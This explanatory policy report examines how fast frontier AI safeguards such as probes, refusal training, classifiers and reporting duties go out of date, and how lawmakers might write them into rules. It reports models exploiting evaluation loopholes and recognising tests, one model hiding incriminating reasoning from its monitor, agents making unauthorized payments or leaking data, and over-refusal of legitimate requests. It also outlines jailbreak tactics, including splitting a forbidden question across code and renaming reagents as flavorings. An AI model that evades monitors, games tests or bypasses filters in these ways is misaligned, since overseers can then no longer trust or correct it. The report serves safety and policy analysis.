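# How fast frontier AI safeguards go out of date, and what that means for writing them into law

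## What ties a safeguard to a model, and where rules can be written

In AI policy, a safeguard is any technical or organizational measure meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from an AI model. Developers of the most capable models rebuild some of their safeguards for almost every new model and carry others over almost unchanged. The European Union and California have begun to require parts of this practice by law. Such laws are hard to draft because a legislature may not revise them for years, and some of the safeguards it might want to require will be out of date before then.

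Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the component of the filter that uses the least compute, a linear probe. While a model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe takes those numbers (ψ), weights them, adds them up, and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful: p = σ(W·ψ + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training fits the weights W and the constant b to the activations of one particular model. A newly trained model computes different activations, so there is no reason to expect the old W to work on it. Somebody has to refit the probe and then recheck how high a score should count as suspicious.

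By contrast, California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets a 15-day reporting deadline that does not need to be revised when a new model comes out. The law, reproduced in the AI-law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer of a frontier model to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

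The probe is a model-specific safeguard because its developer must rebuild, retune or revalidate it when the model changes. The reporting duty is model-agnostic because it can stay the same when the model changes. The useful life of either is the time from the day it is specified until it no longer does what it was specified to do.

Neither label fits perfectly. A classifier is a program, separate from the model or attached to it, that marks inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless and can block them. The probe is an attached classifier, but Anthropic's filter also uses a separate one, and separate classifiers seem to transfer better between models. Cunningham and colleagues compared a design guarding Claude Opus 4 with another guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. They did not think the mismatch mattered much, since earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier.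 The reporting duty has the opposite flaw. Its 15-day deadline applies only to incidents involving a "frontier model", which the statute defines by an amount of computing power, and that threshold can go out of date even if the duty itself is sound.

Two other common safeguards tend to be model-specific. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and its effect exists only in the trained model. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a network attack. Evaluators can reuse its questions for a while, but a clean result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

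### How often the leading model changes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. "General-purpose" means able to perform a wide variety of tasks, as in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The definition of a frontier model is relative, so a model can stop being one without changing. A model generation is a newly trained model or a major retraining that changes what a developer's systems can do, but not a minor update.

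The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Safeguards almost certainly need rebuilding less often than every seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and The Decoder noted in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the jumps between leaders have become smaller as well as faster. The lead also passes between companies, and OpenAI does not have to refit a probe when Google releases a model. The relevant interval for a safety team is the one between its own company's models. Epoch AI's table of models lists six releases in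 Anthropic's Opus line between May 22, 2025 and May 28, 2026, or one every ten or eleven weeks. It is hard to judge from outside how many of the six were new generations, because a change in version number from 4.6 to 4.7 does not show how much retraining was done.

The pace had not dropped by autumn 2026. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to November 18, and 44 for the year so far, including small and cheap models. That month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different capability index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

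### Three ways of going stale

A safeguard can stop working, stop informing or stop applying.

Persistent attackers can make a safeguard inadequate even if the model stays the same. One example is Anthropic's earlier filter, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which checked incoming requests and outgoing text separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that an attacker could break a forbidden question into pieces, scatter them through a codebase and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. That is a low rate, but four of the 13 were single strategies that drew substantial answers to every target question, and anyone can reuse such a strategy once it circulates. The replacement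 came out in January 2026, a year after the original.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or rules anything out. Suppose a developer argues that its model is not dangerous because it fails most of a set of hacking exercises. The argument has some force, but it no longer holds once the model passes them all, and the developer then knows very little about what harder tasks the model can do. By contrast, MirrorCode, in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, still had room for higher scores in July, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56%.

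Tests can also lose their value without saturating. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This seems worse than saturation, because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities still looks reassuring.

A legal definition goes out of date when it no longer covers the models it was meant for. Many definitions use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a legal duty applies. In California's SB 53 the threshold is 10^26 operations. When the law was enacted on September 29, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about two-thirds of the threshold, and that training xAI's Grok 4, which scores lower, took five times the threshold. Epoch AI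 marks both estimates as speculative, and the statutory count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so GPT-5 may exceed the threshold. But if the estimate is right, the highest-scoring model on the day of enactment fell outside a definition meant for the frontier. By April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro had practically the same score as GPT-5, with an estimated training computation of less than a tenth of the threshold.

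Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. Someone who breaks a filter may tell the developer, and test scores show when a test is saturated. But there is no visible sign when a legal definition stops applying, because developers outside it have no duty to file reports. If the Office of Emergency Services receives no reports, it can't tell whether there were no accidents or the definition no longer covered the developers who had them.

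### Objective, activity and technique

Separating a safeguard into three parts makes it easier to judge how long it will last. The parts are an objective (the harm to prevent or the question to answer), an activity that someone has to carry out, and a technique or number that specifies how to do it.

| Safeguard | Objective | Required activity | Technique or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter | Keep a model from giving detailed help with weapons | Screen exchanges between users and the model | Probe weights, cutoff score, choice of classifier |
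| Capability evaluation | Learn what harm a model could do before its release | Test each new model for dangerous abilities | The particular questions and the pass mark |
| Incident reporting | Get news of emerging dangers to public authorities quickly | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, 24 hours, 10^26 operations |

When Anthropic revised its filter, the objective stayed the same and the activity barely changed. The company still screened exchanges, but it now judged each answer together with its question. Nearly everything in the last column changed. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a two-stage design, built the later classifiers from a newer model, and added the probes. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the old one raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

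If a legislature had copied best practice in 2025 and required "an input classifier and an output classifier", then a year later Anthropic would have had to keep that weaker, more intrusive design or run it alongside its replacement. A law requiring developers to screen for weapons-related requests would not have needed amending.

Some numbers are safer to put in a statute than others, and one that describes people and offices will probably outlast one that describes models. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline reflects a judgment about how long people need to investigate an accident and how soon officials need to hear of it, and neither depends much on how capable the model is. The deadline could still become outdated if AI incidents came to unfold over hours. The 10^26 threshold is a proxy for capability, and AI engineers work to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

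### Statute, regulation and guidance

Statute is law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it covers, courts enforce it, and only the legislature can amend it. The 15-day deadline is an example. The EU's AI Act is also a statute in this sense because the EU's legislature adopted it, although it is officially a "regulation" in EU law.

Regulations, in the ordinary sense, are rules that an agency or the executive makes under powers from a statute. In the EU, they include delegated acts. Regulations bind as firmly as the statute and are usually quicker to change, but they must stay within the powers it grants. Under SB 53, for instance, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of California's own, provided the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The Office must revoke such a regulation if the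 federal rule no longer meets that standard.

Guidance consists of non-binding texts on how to meet a duty, such as codes of practice and technical standards. Agencies, standards bodies or groups of experts write them. The AI Act contains safety duties for providers of the most advanced models, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out ways to fulfil them. Bengio and colleagues list evaluations, risk mitigation, information security and incident reporting among these. A developer can ignore the code without breaking the law, but it must still meet the statutory duties some other way.

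Drafters in California have moved the same item from one level to another. According to a July 2025 committee analysis from the California Assembly, a draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. Under the enacted version, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions, every year from 2027, a role California Assembly staff described as offering guidance to the Legislature. One version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, would instead have moved the compute threshold out of the statute by having an agency set the number of operations from 2027. A floor of $100 million in computing cost would have stayed in the statute, according to the California Assembly analysis.

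Much of the detail is outside all three levels, in frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' own published plans for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, surveys twelve of them. All twelve include a policy for updating the document, and nine set thresholds of dangerous capability. SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to publish one and comply with it. A developer may still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Some legislators would leave more judgment to private parties by having governments license independent verification organizations to assess developers' safety practices.

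A simple rule of thumb is to put short-lived measures in guidance, which is easier to rewrite, and long-lived ones in statute. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules can quickly become outdated. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

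The rule would weaken enforcement. Filters, refusal training and capability evaluations are among the shorter-lived safeguards, but they are also the most directly tied to preventing harm, and the rule would put them where a developer in a hurry can most easily drop them. The rule also assumes that each safeguard has a single useful life by which it can be sorted, which is doubtful for both the weapons filter and the reporting duty. Careful wording can also keep a requirement useful for longer. A measure in the EU code, quoted by METR, requires signatories to define levels of risk for their models, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. That requirement rises as models advance, without needing amendment, and a legislature could write it into a statute just as easily.

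## Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model itself, so a developer can't transfer the result to a successor model. The training method remains useful for much longer than the result does.

### How a developer trains refusals

OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment for its o1 and o3 models. The method starts from a written policy that sets out which answers are acceptable for each category of risk, such as crime, privacy or sexual content. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the later steps. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a user's request along with the relevant policy, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI records the reasoning and the answer as an example conversation. A second model checks each answer against the policy, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones.

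The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model in training learns to reproduce the examples. OpenAI first removes the policy text from the requests, so the model has to learn to apply the rules without seeing them. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, a reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. In ordinary refusal training, the reward depends on whether the model refused when it should have.

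Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes testing the finished model and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards on running online influence campaigns. The finished model refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of running a campaign by itself. Refusals are stored in the model's weights, so if a developer releases the weights, other people can weaken the refusals by further training, and the developer can't recall the copies.

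A developer can reuse its policy, collection of requests and training procedure for its next model. It can also reuse old attacks as tests. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) that testers had found in earlier rounds, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September. But a developer has to repeat the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and testing for each new model, because the same training can produce different behavior in a different model. It may also want new example answers, since an older, weaker model wrote the old ones.

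### From refusals to safe completions

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI changed what it trained its models to do. Yuan and colleagues, who all worked there, thought that refusal training taught models to focus on the user's intent, when the danger lies in what the answer contains. In their example, o3 fully answered one question about pyrotechnics but refused another that asked for the same facts, because the second seemed more malicious. The problem is worst for dual-use requests, such as many questions in biology and cybersecurity, which may be legitimate but could do harm if answered in enough detail.

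OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime first. Under the old version, the model had to refuse any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or anything closely resembling one. The new test is whether the answer would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves operate, but not give usable instructions. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

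Supervised fine-tuning then taught three kinds of response, where there had been two. The model could answer in full, give a high-level answer without operational detail (a "safe completion"), or refuse with a reason and a constructive alternative. The larger change was to the reward in reinforcement learning:

r = h · s

Here s is how well the answer complies with the policy and h is how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. If the model fully answers a dangerous request, h = 1 and s = 0, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with s = 1 and h = 0.6 would get 0.6. So the model learns to help as much as the policy allows.

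The formula can still favor minor violations, though, because they get intermediate values of s. A very helpful answer that slightly breaks the policy (h = 1, s = 0.7) would earn more than the safe overview. This matters less if the reward model scores borderline answers harshly.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair were experimental models, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, that differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differed in architecture, data and general ability. The researchers ran about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT through each model four times and had a reasoning model grade the answers.

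GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice the second lowest.

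On 620 requests related to biological weapons, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The production models differed more in how harmful their unsafe answers were. Moderately or highly harmful answers made up 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

OpenAI also had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 requests, without showing them its policy or telling them which model wrote each answer. Three to five people judged each pair.

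| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence about the method, because some of GPT-5's larger advantage probably came from its other improvements. The pair suggests that the method makes models much more helpful and slightly safer. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models, with requests drawn from its own users.

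### What a duty to refuse would have done

A statutory duty to refuse would have looked uncontroversial in 2023. Yuan and colleagues themselves call outright refusal an appropriate policy for early models such as the first GPT-4. OpenAI kept this policy through several models over about 29 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-5's in August 2025.

If a statute had required developers to train their models to refuse any request for advice on committing a crime, many of OpenAI's partial answers would have been illegal, probably including the overview of car theft. OpenAI could still have added explanations and alternatives to its refusals. The cautious way to comply would have been to refuse whole subjects, such as virology, which would have left students and researchers without help. OpenAI could instead have read the statute as covering only users who show bad intent, and kept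 answering ambiguous requests in full. That seems worse, because it would have kept the weakness that safe completions were meant to fix.

Judging by the controlled pair, such a law would have deprived users of a good deal of help and the public of a small improvement in safety. It would also have encouraged regulators to count refusals, even though a model can refuse less often while its answers become less dangerous.

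The duty still has some advantages. A regulator can easily see whether a model refused, but whether an answer materially helped a criminal is a matter of judgment, and under OpenAI's policy, OpenAI makes that judgment. A strict duty might also have prevented the small decline on malicious requests.

A narrower duty, to refuse when the user states an intention to cause serious harm, would have kept some of this clarity without blocking the change. Legislators could also have regulated the content of answers, by requiring developers to keep their models from giving meaningful help with serious crimes. A developer could meet that duty with refusals, safe completions or some later technique, which is useful while researchers are still trying different ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with safe, informative answers, but its own method keeps the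 existing refusal boundary and makes responses to requests beyond it more constructive.

### Changes from one model to the next

A model can get worse at handling harmful requests even as its developer tries to improve it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update to ChatGPT, compares successive models on difficult requests. It scores each model by the share of its answers that did not break OpenAI's policies, with no external filters applied.

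| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Self-harm | 84.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Nonviolent crime | 93.4% | 95.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

OpenAI tested the models on requests that its existing models handled badly, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. The declines for gore and sexual content between June and August were statistically significant. OpenAI added a separate measure to keep graphic sexual material from reaching users. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model released on the same day, scored 86.5% on gore, ten points above Sol.

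The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant changed the gore score by 19 points, more than the move to GPT-5.6 did. A law that required new refusal tests only for a new model generation could miss some of the largest changes. Requiring tests after any update that retrains the model would be safer.

Refusal scores can change for reasons other than a change in the model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score for hateful content fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps revising its policies, graders and test requests. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether refusals have improved over several years.

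New versions of Anthropic's models also improve in some ways and get worse in others. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5 was about as safe as Opus 4.8 overall, although Anthropic thought its answers were sometimes too long and detailed in conversations about reducing harm, such as those about safer drug use.

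### Long tasks with tools

The usual refusal test sends a model one message and grades its reply. That made sense when a model could only produce text. An agent, a model that carries out a task with tools such as a browser or an email account, can do harm before it writes its final message, and that message may look harmless. An agent may also overstep a legitimate request, which it had no reason to refuse. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

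OpenAI has changed its tests accordingly. Its main measure for Astra is a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words, and it grades tasks that involve tools separately. OpenAI also tests conversations about violence or self-harm in which the danger isn't clear from any single message.

In another set of tests, models worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely, so a model that refused everything would have been useless. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. OpenAI then gave both models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%.

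The policy is text that the model receives with its instructions, so OpenAI can easily use it with a new model and revise it quickly without retraining. But it prevented almost 11 unintended outcomes per 100 cases with Sol and fewer than one with Astra, which already avoided most of them. A rule that agents must get approval before consequential actions could stay the same for years, but a developer would still have to measure its effect with each model.

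### Readable reasoning

Training can also change how much a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, reveals about its behavior. Developers use other models to monitor these steps for misconduct. In April 2026 OpenAI found GPT-5.5 about as easy to monitor as earlier GPT-5 models, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes escaped detection when OpenAI instructed it to, though under artificial conditions, and it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, a monitor can become less useful without anyone altering it. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent Astra set. Astra uses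 "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts feared that other companies would take this design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A law that only required developers to monitor chains of thought would not address this problem, because a developer could comply with a model whose reasoning revealed very little.

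## Input and output classifiers

A developer can also put filters around a model and replace them later without retraining the model. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it. If either flags harmful content, the system stops the exchange or passes the request to a less capable model.

### How a developer builds a classifier

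Anthropic starts from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. An example in *Constitutional Classifiers* allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The list includes allowed content to keep the classifier from blocking harmless questions on the same subject.

A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Anthropic translates and rephrases these examples, disguises some of them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless conversations. It trains a language model on the full set to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

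The finished classifier gives each request a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. The error rates given below for harmless exchanges are close to ones Anthropic has measured, and the other figures are invented.

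| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Share of harmless exchanges blocked | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 4,000 | about 500 |
| Share of all blocks that are correct | 2.3% | 14% |

The high threshold lets through 15 more harmful exchanges a day than the low one, but blocks about 3,500 fewer harmless ones. The low threshold is probably better if those 15 are serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon, but clearly not if they are requests for rude jokes.

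In general, the share of blocks that are correct is b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f), where b is the share of exchanges that are harmful, t is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. When b is tiny, f affects the result far more than t does. Even a classifier that caught all 100 harmful exchanges at the low threshold would raise the share of correct blocks only from 2.3% to 2.4%.

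For its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic tried many combinations of input and output thresholds. It kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful blocks, such as at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals in ordinary multi-turn conversations. The result depends on the conversations sampled, so a new model that attracts more biologists would need another check even if the classifier hadn't changed.

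### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Anthropic first tested a prototype designed to favor safety heavily over convenience. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs reward programs for finding security flaws, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. They looked for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single strategy that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report.

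The participants spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours on the task and sent in 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. One had seemed to, only because a mistake in the deployment let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many requests for a usable product.

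The next version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

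The rise in refusals was small partly because the subject was narrow. When Anthropic used the same method with a list covering all four kinds of weapon, the classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system designed to block answers to questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got it to answer at least one of eight test questions together spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked on every question.

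The conditions favored the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to test the answer in practice. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers all week, though in normal use it could have investigated persistent offenders and fixed the weakness. Still, an unchanged classifier lasted less than a week against many motivated attackers. A law that required developers to install a classifier but not to maintain it wouldn't achieve much.

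### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues built an "exchange classifier" that judges requests and answers together. It was more robust than the 2025 pair but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is the linear probe, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
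|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two separate stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model.

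The same post describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, which probably overstates the progress. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the old design, setting its thresholds by the same method as for the new designs, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. On that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the old design's rate. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate stages, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

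### A closer tie to the guarded model

The successor depends more closely on a particular model than the 2025 classifiers do, because its probe reads that model's activations, while they read only text. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a probe to Claude Sonnet 4 for their experiments, and the production system has one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For suspicious exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the separate classifier's. If Anthropic moved the system to a new model and kept the old probe, the probe's score would be meaningless but would still have more than half the weight in the final score.

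Developers have a good reason to accept this, because a probe uses activations the model already computes and so adds almost no computation. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues worked out for Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe also makes different mistakes from the text classifier, so the two together are more robust than either alone.

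Refitting a probe probably takes little work too, since a quarter of the training examples was enough and more did not help. Checking that the refitted system still withstands attack would take much more work if it requires anything like another 1,700 hours of testing.

A text-only classifier also goes out of date, though more slowly. It can fall behind if the model it guards learns languages that the smaller classifier can't handle. Developers may also replace a working classifier because one built on a newer base model performs better. Updating the second-stage classifier alone cut the cost of Anthropic's system by two-thirds.

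### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

Anthropic's figures come from testing its own products. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has attacked the safeguards of several companies and recorded how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak. An attack counts as one if it reliably extracts forbidden answers that are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

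The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the later system's, about 40 times as long. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

The UK government described the change as one "between model generations", but the institute doesn't name the systems or say whether one company made both. The two systems may differ mainly in how much their makers spent on safeguards. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gave jailbreak times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The test also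 measures whether a model complies, not whether a novice could use the answer.

Safeguards do not seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. Using data from a public competition, the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so test scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses. A legislature therefore can't count on the next generation of models to be safer unless the law requires companies to make them safer.

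The institute also tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against malicious cyber requests in April 2026. According to The Decoder, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The cyber and biological misuse tests covered different subjects and probably different systems, so the difference between six hours and seven doesn't show a decline.

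Expert hours may not remain a good measure for long. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, and an attacker with such a tool needs fewer hours of human work. Money may be a better unit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimates vary more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break.

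### New dangers need new filters

A filter for weapons questions can work perfectly and still let through a request to write ransomware, because nothing in its constitution or training data concerns ransomware. As models became capable of serious network attacks, Anthropic had to add separate cyber classifiers. For Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups:

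| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block many as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws in code | Allow |

Anthropic blocks part of the low-risk group to leave a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Even so, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the classifiers. Before redeploying the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, which Anthropic thought had only given access to routine defensive work.

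Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but is willing to let it find the rest. Requests therefore move from the high-risk group to the low-risk one as competitors improve, even if nobody edits the policy. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks also depends on what other tools can do. It would treat a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell flaw as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, and as harmless today, when every scanner detects it. A relative standard like this needs no amendment to stay current, but somebody has to keep measuring what other models can do.

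Fable 5 also had safeguards against helping people develop frontier language models, and at first users could not see when these took effect. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible. It also warned that users might see more wrongful blocks while it adapted its classifiers to new threats. Each filter adds its own wrongful blocks, so the total can grow even if every filter is well made.

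### Filtering by user

Better classifiers can't solve every case, because a security tester and a criminal may send identical requests. Anthropic therefore verifies some users and blocks them less. Its *Cyber Verification Program* used to offer a single level of access, for Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers (Defense, Red Team and Specialized), starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

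Applicants describe their security work, prove their identity and attest to security controls, which become stricter in the higher tiers. Individuals can get only Defense access. For Specialized access, Anthropic reviews each new organization in depth with the US government. It may later narrow or withdraw access, and by default it keeps program data to look for misuse.

A verified identity should outlast any classifier, since a hospital's security team is the same team after a new model comes out. The permission attached to that identity is less durable. Members of Anthropic's earlier programs keep access to existing models on the old terms but move to the new tiers for the new models. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier program for selected partners, need no new approval for Specialized access, but Anthropic promises this only for "current models". This limit makes sense because an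 organization that Anthropic trusts with one model may lack the security to protect access to a much more capable one.

### What carries over to the next model

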